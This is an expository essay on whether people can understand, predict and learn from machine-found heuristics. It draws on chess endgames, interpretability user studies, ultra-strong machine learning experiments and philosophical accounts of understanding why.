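Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used chess to show that people need more than a rule they can carry out. His *Human Window on the World* (1985) describes a program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977 for the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had computed a move for every position and stored the moves in a table with about four million entries. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, reports that two International Masters played the side with the queen, which can nearly always force a win, and repeatedly failed to beat the table. They wanted to know the key ideas behind its defence, but the table contained only positions and moves.

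A person could play a chess endgame from a printed table by looking up each position. Michie called such a program executable by humans but not intelligible to them. At the opposite extreme, a program contains only the rules of chess and searches through every continuation. It is intelligible, because anyone who knows chess can check that it is correct, but nobody can carry out the search in their head. The human window is the range of programs between these extremes that people can both execute and understand. A program in the window might divide the endgame into stages with recognizable goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

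Michie thought the window mattered wherever people supervise machines. Van Emden and Vellino recount his example of a Dutch steel mill in the 1970s, where operators could override a computer that controlled the rollers. The operators couldn't understand what the computer was doing, so they were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they needed to.

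A compact program can still be hard for people to understand. Michie (1982) compared three ways for a computer to classify chess positions. A machine-made decision tree took 0.96 milliseconds and used 2,500 words of memory, while a look-up table took 1.12 milliseconds and used 67,700 words, and a search took 7.67 milliseconds and used 2,100 words. The tree was the fastest and almost the smallest. But in a doctoral thesis from the same period, Shapiro reported that machine-made rules had tended to be opaque to their users.

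The right vocabulary can make any rule short. Suppose "flurm" means any chess position in which a neural network would advance a pawn. Then "advance a pawn in flurm positions" describes part of the network's play in six words, but it helps nobody who can't recognize a flurm position. In the mathematical theory of description length, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them. For a human reader, the definitions of unfamiliar terms serve as the translator, and they can be much longer than the rule.

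### Can people learn the missing concepts?

People learn new concepts all the time, so a rule that uses unfamiliar ones may only need a glossary. In the two-threshold rule for packing bins, we could call a gap of at most 7 "snug" and a gap of more than 21 "roomy". The rule is then to use the snuggest bin if there is a snug one, otherwise the oldest roomy one, and otherwise a new bin. A packer can learn the two words in a minute and use them for every item.

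Lage and colleagues found that named chunks slowed people down, but they tested new names without giving anyone time to get used to them, so their finding doesn't refute this reply. They suggest testing whether the result holds when concepts are more familiar or appear more often. In Muggleton and colleagues' second experiment, most students could not work out an unfamiliar relation from examples but could apply a written definition of it, which also suggests that people can use new concepts if someone defines them.

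Shapiro built rules from concepts that an expert already had. In his method, called structured induction, the expert divides a problem into smaller ones and supplies examples, and a program learns a rule for each part. Shapiro reported that the rules classified chess endgames correctly and that people could understand them.

Restricting a program to forms that suit people might make its heuristics worse, but this does not always happen. Wang (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Formula-Represented Heuristic Functions in Grid Pathfinding*, studied machine-made formulas that guide the search for a path across a video-game map. One of them is

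*v* + 44.9 × max(*h*, *v*)

where *h* and *v* are the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. Wang's software splits this into *v* + 44.9*h* where the horizontal distance is larger and 45.9*v* elsewhere, and colours the map to show where each part applies. Limiting the length of the parts did not, in general, make the search perform worse.

The glossary reply works best for concepts that have a short definition and come up often. "Snug" meets both conditions, but "flurm" may have no definition shorter than the network itself. People learn some concepts from examples alone, such as what a spaniel looks like, so a chess player might learn to recognize flurm positions by seeing enough of them. That depends on whether the positions share a pattern that people can pick up, and naming them does not create one.

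## Predictability: foreseeing what the heuristic will do

A chess player who learned to recognize flurm positions could predict when the network would advance a pawn, even if they couldn't write down a rule. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) defines a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results".

The definition requires both accuracy and speed, but one can improve without the other. Kim and colleagues' method summarizes a large set of images by picking out typical images (prototypes) and atypical ones (criticisms). In their pilot study, four people assigned each new photograph to one of six groups, such as red foxes or kit foxes. They were right 87.5% of the time and took 1.37 minutes per question when shown prototypes and criticisms, compared with 75% and 1.04 minutes when shown prototypes alone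 (results reproduced in Jitkrittum's 2017 slides of the same title). Four people are too few to show which display is better.

People can predict a heuristic's output without working through its rule. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, give the example of a network that tells dogs from cats. Nobody could run it by hand, but anyone who knows what cats look like can predict how an accurate network will classify a new photograph. They rely on a mental model, a working picture of how a system behaves, which can be accurate without resembling the mechanism. People use refrigerator controls in the same way, without knowing how the cooling cycle works.

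Anyone who can run a rule by hand can predict its output by running it, though perhaps slowly. A packer might take ten seconds to find the right bin by applying the two-threshold rule, while a colleague who has watched the rule for a month may know the bin at a glance.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Researchers measure predictability with two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input.

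Suppose someone has seen the two-threshold rule put an item of size 60 into a bin with 100 units left instead of one with 75. A counterfactual question would be where the item would have gone if its size had been 70. If they have concluded that the rule prefers emptier bins, they will answer wrongly, because the rule would put it in the fuller bin, where it fits tightly.

Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed both tests in 2017, had people edit the input to change the output. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) used this version with 340 people, who had a set of weights, a decision tree or both to help them anticipate a small network's outputs for wines or mushrooms. They were worse at changing an output than at predicting one, since changing it means reasoning backwards. Weights helped more with the wines, where each attribute had a roughly linear effect, and trees helped more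 with the mushrooms. People also predicted less accurately when they had to remember a tree than when they could read it, but having to remember weights did not lower their accuracy.

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers need to know how well people predict without it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time. Someone who ignored the network and judged every review correctly would match about 81% of its outputs. To remove this advantage, Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that the network was wrong on half of them.

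Some methods include the model's output in the explanation, so a person who sees the explanation of a case can read off the decision without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal avoided this by testing people on cases other than the ones explained.

The simplest way to get a baseline is to test the same predictor twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor answers a counterfactual question first without an explanation and then with one. Human predictors, however, may do better the second time just from practice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, therefore assigned different people to different conditions. One group saw no explanations, and another saw sham ones, which highlighted eye-catching parts of an image without using the classifier. The sham group tested whether any extra picture, however uninformative,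 would make people pay more attention.

Researchers now run similar comparisons on language models' explanations of themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and models as predictors, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses only models.

### Explanations that did not help

Hase and Bansal were the first to compare explanations with a proper baseline in this way. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted a network's guesses about the film reviews and about whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, they were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes.

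The researchers tried five kinds of explanation. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one input. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points. Prototypes, which here compare an input with a similar known case, raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points. No other effect was statistically significant, whether the researchers grouped the results by subject or by type of test. A combination of four methods did not clearly help.

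Even the two successes are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made twenty overlapping comparisons, and one in twenty would reach the usual significance threshold by chance. Colin and colleagues objected that every student predicted the same cases first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the gain. The methods that seemed to fail could still have a modest benefit, because the margins of error, around 10 points, were too wide to rule one out.

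One of the reviews suggests why an accurate explanation can fail to help people predict the network's verdict. The network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. One method explained that the word "bittersweet" was enough to make a positive verdict very likely. The counterfactual version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network classified it as negative. The explanation covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help with the counterfactual. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions of the new verdict were correct.

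The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. The combined explanations were among the best rated, although they did not clearly improve predictions.

More recent evidence also shows that how predictable a system feels can differ from how well people predict it. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduced a questionnaire with items such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." In an experiment with 200 people and a classifier of positive and negative text, adding explanations changed how predictable the system felt but not how accurately people predicted it. People who scored higher on the questionnaire did tend to predict better, but those who trusted the system more tended to predict worse.

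Colin and colleagues found larger benefits, but only for some tasks. They tested 1,150 people on image classifiers, using six methods that produce heatmaps showing which parts of an image mattered to a decision. Participants studied five images with the classifier's decisions, predicted its decisions on seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice with fresh images.

The first classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, people who had studied with the best heatmaps predicted 84% of its decisions, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. Another classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. Several heatmap methods helped here, but less. People who had studied with the best one predicted 86% of decisions in the last round, compared with 79% for people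 without heatmaps.

The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had misclassified. None of the six methods produced a significant improvement. Colin and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps failed because they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not what about those parts mattered. A heatmap might highlight the ears of both kinds of fox without revealing whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. In support of this, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

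They also checked whether heatmaps that scored higher on faithfulness, the field's usual standard, were more useful to people. Faithfulness is measured by how far the classifier's score drops when the highlighted pixels are removed. It did not predict usefulness, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. Accurate information about a model may not help people if they cannot turn it into a rule for new cases.

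### When people need no explanation

Popowski and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They gave people no explanations and asked which algorithms people could predict just from watching them. Their theory is that people can accurately predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- It is available, meaning that its concept comes easily to mind in the setting where people meet it.
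- It is compact, meaning that people can hold what it does as a single concept. Several quantities can count as one if people already group them, as they do with "engagement".
- It is aligned, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way.

Each condition corresponds to a step in forming a mental model. A person has to notice what the algorithm responds to, combine these observations into one idea, and apply that idea to new cases to get the same results as the algorithm. The theory does not limit how complicated the algorithm can be internally.

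To test it, Popowski and colleagues built 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X and assigned about 50 of their 1,250 participants to each. Participants first spent at least a minute studying a feed of at least 12 posts, half ranked very high and half very low. They then practised on ten pairs of posts, predicting which post the algorithm would rank higher and learning whether they were right. The test was 30 more pairs without feedback, on which guessing would score 50%.

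| What the algorithm ranks highest | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The best-written posts, as scored by the language model GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posts where commas make up most of the punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Posts with the most likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| Posts with the most likes, after some posts swap places at random | Yes | Yes | No |

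Participants averaged 85% on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the other twenty. The lowest average for any of the five was 79.6%, and the highest for any of the twenty was 61.6%. Meeting only one or two of the conditions brought no significant benefit.

A heuristic that is simple to compute can still be hard to predict. People could hardly predict how posts would rank by their number of commas or first-person pronouns, even though a few lines of code can count either. They did far better at predicting GPT-4o's judgments of how well written a post was and how factually it presented its content, although each judgment requires an enormous amount of computation.

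The comma ranking was hard to predict because people had to discover the rule for themselves. Anyone told to count commas could have made the predictions, though slowly. Participants whose mental model matched the algorithm completely scored 97.5%, so people who found the rule could usually apply it. But only 133 of the 1,250 participants described a model that matched well or completely, and 125 of those had one of the five algorithms that met all the conditions.

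When people could not find the right idea, they fell back on familiar ones. Among participants whose algorithm did not use likes, retweets or other engagement, 44% believed that engagement played a part. Some kept adding features as the practice questions proved them wrong, and ended with a list such as views, retweets, date and whether the post mentioned Trump or Biden. They seldom said how the features combined, which made their theories hard to use and hard to disprove.

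One weakness of the theory is that alignment nearly restates predictability, since it already requires that a person with the right concept will get the algorithm's answers. Another is that the researchers decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions. In an earlier version of the study, people predicted a ranking by likes divided by views better than chance, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. They later dropped this ranking, partly because it was unclear whether an algorithm that uses two quantities counts as compact.

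The scores would also be lower in an ordinary feed, because every test pair matched a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, and participants never had to compare two posts of similar rank. Still, the contrast between commas and writing quality is strong evidence that the complexity of a calculation is distinct from the difficulty of predicting it.

### Does predicting a rule mean understanding it?

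Colin and colleagues make the case for prediction in their title, "What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand." Someone who has grasped a rule from past decisions should be able to apply it to new ones. If an explanation doesn't improve a person's predictions, it hasn't taught them the rule. Testing predictions is a useful safeguard because people can like an explanation that has taught them nothing.

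Researchers often assume that anyone who can predict a rule's output understands the rule, though this does not follow from the claim that understanding a rule lets people predict its output. Colin and colleagues say that people can interpret a linear classifier because they can predict its output. Hase and Bansal take successful prediction as a sign that a person understands why a model gives the outputs it does.

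People can predict an algorithm without understanding it when its rankings happen to correlate with something else in the posts they see. About 8% of Popowski and colleagues' participants scored 80% or more with a mental model that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. One woman scored 87% by putting the post with fewer words first, although her algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns were almost always right because they gave a lower rank to posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old.

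A harder test can show that people who predict a heuristic correctly don't understand it, but only if the tester knows which correlations to break. In a follow-up to their earlier study, Popowski and colleagues chose posts without the correlations that participants had been using, and accuracy fell, which would not have happened if participants had really understood the heuristic. In the likes condition, ranking the test pairs by replies, retweets or views always gave the same answers as ranking them by likes, so more pairs of that kind could not have exposed the mistake. A counterfactual question could have exposed it by asking what the heuristic would do if a post's likes went up and nothing else changed.

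Rare failures are a more serious problem, because a high average can hide them. Suppose a cat detector is right on 980 of 1,000 photographs. A person who always predicts the correct label will foresee 98% of its outputs but none of its 20 mistakes. The same person would score 50% on a test where the detector is wrong half the time, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Doing better is hard. On Colin and colleagues' fox photographs, people without heatmaps predicted only about 60% of the model's decisions, and heatmaps did not help.

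How much this matters depends on what the person needs. Popowski and colleagues note that someone browsing for entertainment may need to know only that a feed favours popular posts and pushes down inappropriate ones. Someone who writes about past self-harm to find others in recovery needs to know exactly which posts the feed treats as inappropriate. They accept that foreseeing errors often requires knowledge of what happens inside the algorithm, which their theory does not cover. The converse is therefore false if the person's predictions are only accurate on average. It becomes plausible only if the person can also predict how the heuristic handles unusual inputs and when it makes mistakes.

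The original claim, that a person who cannot predict a rule does not understand it, is hard to apply to rules that involve randomness. A feed might show the more-liked of two posts first 80% of the time and reverse the order at random the rest of the time. The programmer who wrote it would understand it fully but could predict only 80% of its choices. Schuff and colleagues distinguish unpredictability caused by randomness in the system from unpredictability caused by having seen too little of it. Seeing more examples would help a newcomer predict this feed's choices but would not help the programmer, who already knows the rule.

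The claim can still hold if people may answer with probabilities. The programmer would give the more-liked post an 80% chance every time, and that forecast would prove correct over many pairs. Someone who thought the feed ranked posts by date could not forecast as accurately. On this version, understanding a noisy rule means knowing how often it will produce each outcome.

Noise also makes a rule harder to discover. In a study by Popowski and colleagues, one participant's algorithm ranked factual posts above opinions, with errors added. The participant considered the correct rule, "news versus opinion", but abandoned it, apparently because too many posts did not fit. People also do not reliably notice how much noise they face. When Schuff and colleagues made their classifier more random, people predicted it less accurately but did not find it less predictable.

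A deterministic rule can also be hard to predict. Someone who knows BestFit thoroughly may still be surprised when enlarging an item saves a bin. If that person understands BestFit, then either working through the items one by one counts as predicting, however long it takes, or people can understand a rule without being able to predict its results efficiently.

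## Teachability: whether people can learn the heuristic and do better

People affected by a heuristic mostly need to predict it, but those who do the same job as the heuristic can also try to learn it and do the job better. Donald Michie, who described the human window, wanted machines to teach people in this way. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) set out to build programs that could tutor experts in subjects too complex for anyone to master without help.

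One group of researchers studied chess endgames that a computer had already solved completely. A. J. Roycroft, whom they considered the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight but only partly mastered it. The researchers then sent thirteen grandmasters a solution of maximum length from a harder ending, with a queen in place of the knight, and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments stay private.

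### Michie's three criteria

Also in 1988, Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton and colleagues summarize:

- **Weak:** the machine's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** the machine also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** the machine also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data.

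The textbook *Learning to Play* says that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, met only the weak criterion. A decision tree with a million questions could meet the strong criterion even if nobody could use it. Only an experiment on people can show that a program meets the ultra-strong criterion.

For decades nobody tested whether people could learn a machine-learned heuristic and do better with it. Muggleton and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a working definition of comprehension, and add that later definitions of machine learning tended to keep only predictive accuracy, which is easy to measure. They based their own definition on school reading tests, in which a pupil reads a passage and answers questions about it, some requiring inference, and the share of correct answers measures comprehension. In their version, a person reads a program and applies it to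 new cases, and the share of correct answers measures the program's operational comprehensibility.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure how much a machine's explanation helps by its explanatory effect, the difference between two averages:

explanatory effect = score after studying the machine's explanation − score after studying examples alone

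Suppose two groups of packers study the same twenty placements made by the two-threshold rule, and one group also reads the card with the three steps. Both groups then predict where the rule would put ten new items. If the group with the card averages 8.9 correct predictions and the other group averages 6.1, the card has an explanatory effect of +2.8. If a third group reads the original column of eleven conditions instead of the card and averages 5.2, that text has an effect of −0.9, so it is harmful.

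A positive effect here means that the packers learned the rule, but not necessarily that they pack better, since the rule does worse than BestFit on short consignments. Michie's criterion requires better performance, so when the machine's rule is sometimes wrong, a test of the criterion has to measure how well people do the task.

### Learning an invented chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues avoided this complication by inventing a subject in which the rule defined the right answer. They tested 43 cognitive science undergraduates with a good background in logic programming. The students read that one substance can turn into another through either of two reactions, q1 and q2, and saw a list of 21 such changes. They also saw five pairs of substances that were "exothermic" and five that were not.

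A learning program called Metagol had found four rules for when a pair of substances is exothermic. Under these rules, a pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row lead from the first substance to the second. For example, q2 turns ac into ag and q1 turns ag into an, so the pair ac and an is exothermic. There is one rule for each possible two-step sequence of q1 and q2. The relation has the same structure as grandparent, with reactions in place of mothers and fathers.

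The researchers asked 22 students to work out the rule from the examples. Thirteen attempted an answer and one got it right. All 22 then answered seven questions about new pairs, saw Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task first and then went straight to the rules.

| Students | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 1.76 |
| The same students, after seeing the rules | 5.24 |
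| Students who saw the rules at once | 4.33 |

The explanatory effect is 2.57 (4.33 − 1.76) when comparing separate groups, or 3.48 when comparing the same students before and after. Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

The first average leaves out the student who found the rule and answered everything correctly, but including that student would raise it only to about 2.0. A more serious concern is that this is below the score expected from guessing, which is 3, because five questions had two possible answers and two had four. Students could also choose "don't know", and many of those without the rules probably did, so some of the improvement may come from students becoming willing to answer. Even the group that saw the rules at once scored only 1.33 points better than guessing.

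Muggleton and colleagues also do not say whether the rules stayed on the screen during this experiment, so it is unclear whether the students had to remember them. The definition of comprehensibility requires people to answer without looking at the rules again. If the rules stayed visible, the students may have consulted them while answering, which is closer to running a rule by hand than to having learned it.

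### When an explanation makes people worse

Machine-made explanations can also do harm. Ai and colleagues first tried to teach people noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), but found no consistent effect in three groups. They think that the adults already knew the game too well to improve, and that the explanations overwhelmed the schoolchildren. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The islands and resources correspond to the lines on a noughts-and-crosses grid, but few people would notice.

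A program called MIPlain learned how to win from positions of noughts and crosses. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which means holding two of the three places needed for a win while the third is still free. In plain English they are:

- **To win in one move:** complete a line.
- **To win in two moves:** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- **To win in three moves:** make a move that gives you one pair and, once your opponent has blocked it, lets you use the two-move rule.

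Ai and colleagues compared 58 online workers whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more with the right answers shown, and then chose moves in rotated or reflected versions of the original 15. During training, half also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules.

The explanations helped people find two-move wins and made no difference for one-move wins. On three-move wins, people with and without explanations started at the same level, but those who received explanations got worse. Both the gain and the loss were statistically significant. A separate group of students was too small to support a conclusion, since only two of those analysed had trained without explanations.

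To account for these results, Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" with two bounds. One limits how complicated a rule can be before people fail to learn it properly. They assume that a learner searches through possible rules, and they count the possibilities:

number of possible rules = *m*^*n* × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

Here *n* is the number of lines in the rule, *m* is the number of templates a line can follow, *p* is the number of basic concepts, and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a line. The Island Game has four templates, two concepts (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions, so there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possible lines. Two lines allow 1,024 possible rules, four lines about a million, and seven lines about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues estimated that the online workers could cope with two lines and the students with four. They suggest that people learned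 only part of the three-move rule, which has seven lines, and that this left them worse off than if they had relied on their own ideas.

The other bound is that a rule, once learned, can help only if using it takes less mental work than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by counting the symbols a person would have to handle at each step. The two-move rule reduces the work because counting pairs saves a player from imagining the opponent's replies. The one-move rule is to look for a winning move, which people would have done anyway.

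The window fits the results, but Ai and colleagues estimated the two-line and four-line limits from strategies people described in the same experiment. The evidence would be stronger if the limits correctly predicted which rules people could learn in another game.

A rule that is too long to learn at once might still be teachable in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight using a balance scale. The method, merge sort, repeatedly combines small sorted groups into larger ones. People did better when they learned to merge two sorted groups before learning to sort than when they learned in the opposite order.

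### Explanations that impressed AI judges

People wrote the Island Game's explanation templates by hand, which takes expert effort for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate the work with language models. Some models translated a learned logic program into plain English, another combined their translations into one explanation, and a panel of three models judged the result.

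The subject was finding a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good test splits the possible faults into two groups of nearly equal size, so that either result rules out about half of them. If *p* is the share of possible faults in the smaller group, the information the test provides, in bits, is:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With eight suspect connections, a test that splits them into two groups of four provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single connection from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits. The researchers scored people's choices by this measure, adjusted so that the best available test always earned 1 point.

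The AI judges preferred the automated explanations to the hand-written templates from the Island Game and sorting studies, saying the templates lacked context and depth. Their ratings were an unreliable guide to accuracy. Human experts checked the top quarter of the circuit explanations and found that some did not account for the circuit's structure.

The human trial included 144 people. During training, 40 saw only feedback on their answers, 62 also saw the automated explanations, and 42 saw short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works well on all three tasks. The groups did not differ significantly on any task.

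Among the 56 people who had done well on their first trial, the experts' explanations clearly helped with circuits, by about one standard deviation compared with feedback alone, but the automated explanations did not. Ai and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they divided the participants in several ways, so a new trial is needed to confirm the finding. They suggest that the experts' explanations worked better because they were brief and focused on the main rule, whereas the models' explanations were longer.

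The models included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, and newer ones may write better explanations. That would not fix the problem with the judges, because an AI judge that rewards detail and depth will favour longer explanations, including those that are more demanding for a learner than the task requires.

### Teaching grandmasters by example

Undergraduates learning an invented chemistry had no earlier knowledge to build on, and the researchers already knew the rule. Teaching experts something that no person knew before is harder. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to do this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), using AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing itself and became stronger than any human.

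Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that could represent chess concepts. They kept those that seemed new to human chess and that another network could learn from examples, then taught them to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices in example positions, and then solved new positions.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
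|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, by an average of about 22 percentage points, although the fourth gave only one more correct answer in sixteen. Schut and colleagues also describe a case in which the teaching failed.

The teaching method resembles how people pass on their own skills. Michie and Hayes-Michie observed that experts can put surprisingly little of what they know into words, and that they teach apprentices mostly through a well-ordered series of examples. A grandmaster might therefore learn a concept from AlphaZero without being able to state it.

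The study does not establish ultra-strong learning, because it had no comparison group. The grandmasters may have improved because they got used to the kind of position or to AlphaZero's style, or because the later positions were easier. A suitable comparison group would study the same number of AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen at random. If the grandmasters who saw the selected examples improved more than this group, the difference could be attributed to the concepts.

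### Flowcharts for planning

Other researchers convert a machine's strategy into something a person can follow on paper. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, studied how people should gather information before making a decision. Someone choosing an investment, for example, could compare the returns first, drop the weak options, and check the charges and conditions only for the best ones. A strategy is good if it leads to valuable choices without costing too much time and effort:

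value of a strategy = expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking

A learning program can find a strategy that does well on this measure, but the strategy may be too complicated to read. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore wrote a program called AI-Interpret, which translates it in four steps:

1. Record many examples of the strategy in use.
2. Sort the examples into groups that resemble one another.
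3. Find the largest collection of groups that a simple and effective rule can describe.
4. Turn the rule into a flowchart of yes/no questions.

The third step may leave out some of the strategy's behaviour. The flowchart is therefore a simpler heuristic based on the original, and it can be worth teaching even if it doesn't fully describe what the machine does.

In three large experiments, each with a different kind of planning problem, people who received the flowcharts planned better and made better decisions. In a fourth experiment, the flowcharts improved people's decisions significantly more than ordinary training, in which people practised and learned the right decision whenever they made a mistake.

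These were artificial problems in which people uncovered hidden rewards along branching routes before choosing a route. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), a follow-up, suggests that more realistic tasks may need a clearer presentation than a fixed flowchart.

Flowcharts of this kind come close to meeting the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's test of transparency, which is that people can easily memorize a rule, teach it to others and carry it out. The two-threshold rule passes, since a packer could learn its three steps in a few minutes and explain them to a colleague. The rule "always open a new bin" also passes, although it is useless, because the test doesn't cover whether people benefit from learning a rule, as Michie's does. A chess concept that a grandmaster has learned only from examples might pass Michie's test and fail Gigerenzer's, because the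 grandmaster may be unable to explain it to anyone else.

### Is it only drill?

One might object that Michie's criterion measures training and has little to do with understanding, because higher scores can come from drill. A packer who has used the card for a month will place items quickly and correctly out of habit.

The comparison with self-study partly answers this objection. In the Island Game, both groups practised on equivalent positions and saw the right answers, so practice alone cannot explain why one group improved more on two-move wins. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this directly in their fourth experiment, where people did better with flowcharts than with drill. Operational comprehensibility must also be tested on new cases, which someone who had only memorized old answers would get wrong.

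People's descriptions of their choices are less reassuring. Ai and colleagues asked some Island Game players to describe the strategies behind their moves. Among online workers who had seen explanations, only 2 of 37 descriptions of two-move wins covered the strategy well, compared with 1 of 33 among those who had not. All three good descriptions accompanied correct moves, but so did nearly half of the poor ones. Because the researchers asked mainly about moves that had been wrong or slow, these figures probably understate what people knew. Still, some players evidently chose well without being able to say how.

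A harder test is whether people can apply what they learned to a different problem. The sorting study offers some evidence that they can, because people who had learned to merge groups went on to rediscover strategies that divide a problem into smaller ones. The trial with circuits, pipes and lists was designed to test this kind of transfer, but the automated explanations produced no detectable transfer.

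People can also understand a heuristic without doing better. Someone who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly can understand all of MIPlain's rules without playing any better. A retired champion may understand a new chess idea but calculate too slowly to use it in a game. Michie's criterion therefore works best for people who can still improve and are able to carry out the rule.

The reply to the drill objection refutes the claim that people have only formed a habit, but it is weaker against the claim that they have only learned to follow instructions. The chemistry students could answer correctly by checking the four rules one by one, without noticing that the rules amount to "two reactions in a row". A student who noticed this would need to remember only one idea and could recognize the same pattern in a family tree. The seven questions could not distinguish the two kinds of student,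 because both would give the same answers.

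## Whether a person must grasp why the heuristic works

The students who learned the invented chemistry had nothing to gain from asking why its rule worked, because the researchers had made the rule true by definition. But most heuristics work for reasons outside the rule. A person can follow one perfectly without knowing those reasons, though people disagree about whether that matters.

A packer who asks "why?" about the two-threshold rule could be asking any of three questions:

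- How does the rule run? It follows the three steps on the card.
- Why does the system follow this rule? FunSearch built new programs from those that had used few bins on its sample problems, and this one came out best.
- Why does following the rule save bins? That depends on the sizes of the items and on how many are still to come.

The classifier that told huskies from wolves relied on the background. How it did this is a fact about the network, and its training photographs explain why it learned to. Whether the background will keep distinguishing the two animals depends on where people photograph them in future. Grasping why a heuristic works means being able to answer this last kind of question, about its success.

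### What it takes to understand why

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a thing is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words and draw conclusions from the reason. They can also do this for similar cases that nobody has explained to them. Hills contrasts this with knowing why, which a person can gain by taking someone else's word for it.

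Suppose a supervisor tells a packer that the two-threshold rule works because no item is smaller than 20. The packer now knows why, at least in outline, and can repeat the explanation. If the smallest item in the next shipment is 40, a packer who understands the reason will see that any gap below 40 will stay empty, but one who has only memorized the explanation may not see this.

Another philosopher, Paulina Sliwa, argues that understanding why is a kind of knowledge. On her view, the packer who is baffled by the new consignment doesn't know enough. In practice, the two accounts suggest the same test of understanding, which is to change the case and ask the person what follows.

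Henk de Regt argues that a scientific theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. Similarly, someone who grasps why the two-threshold rule works can see, without simulating it, that it will tend to leave more half-empty bins when the items run out.

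De Regt accepts that a false theory can pass his test, whereas Hills requires the explanation to be true. Hills's requirement is better for deciding when to stop using a heuristic, because a false explanation can mislead people about when the heuristic fails.

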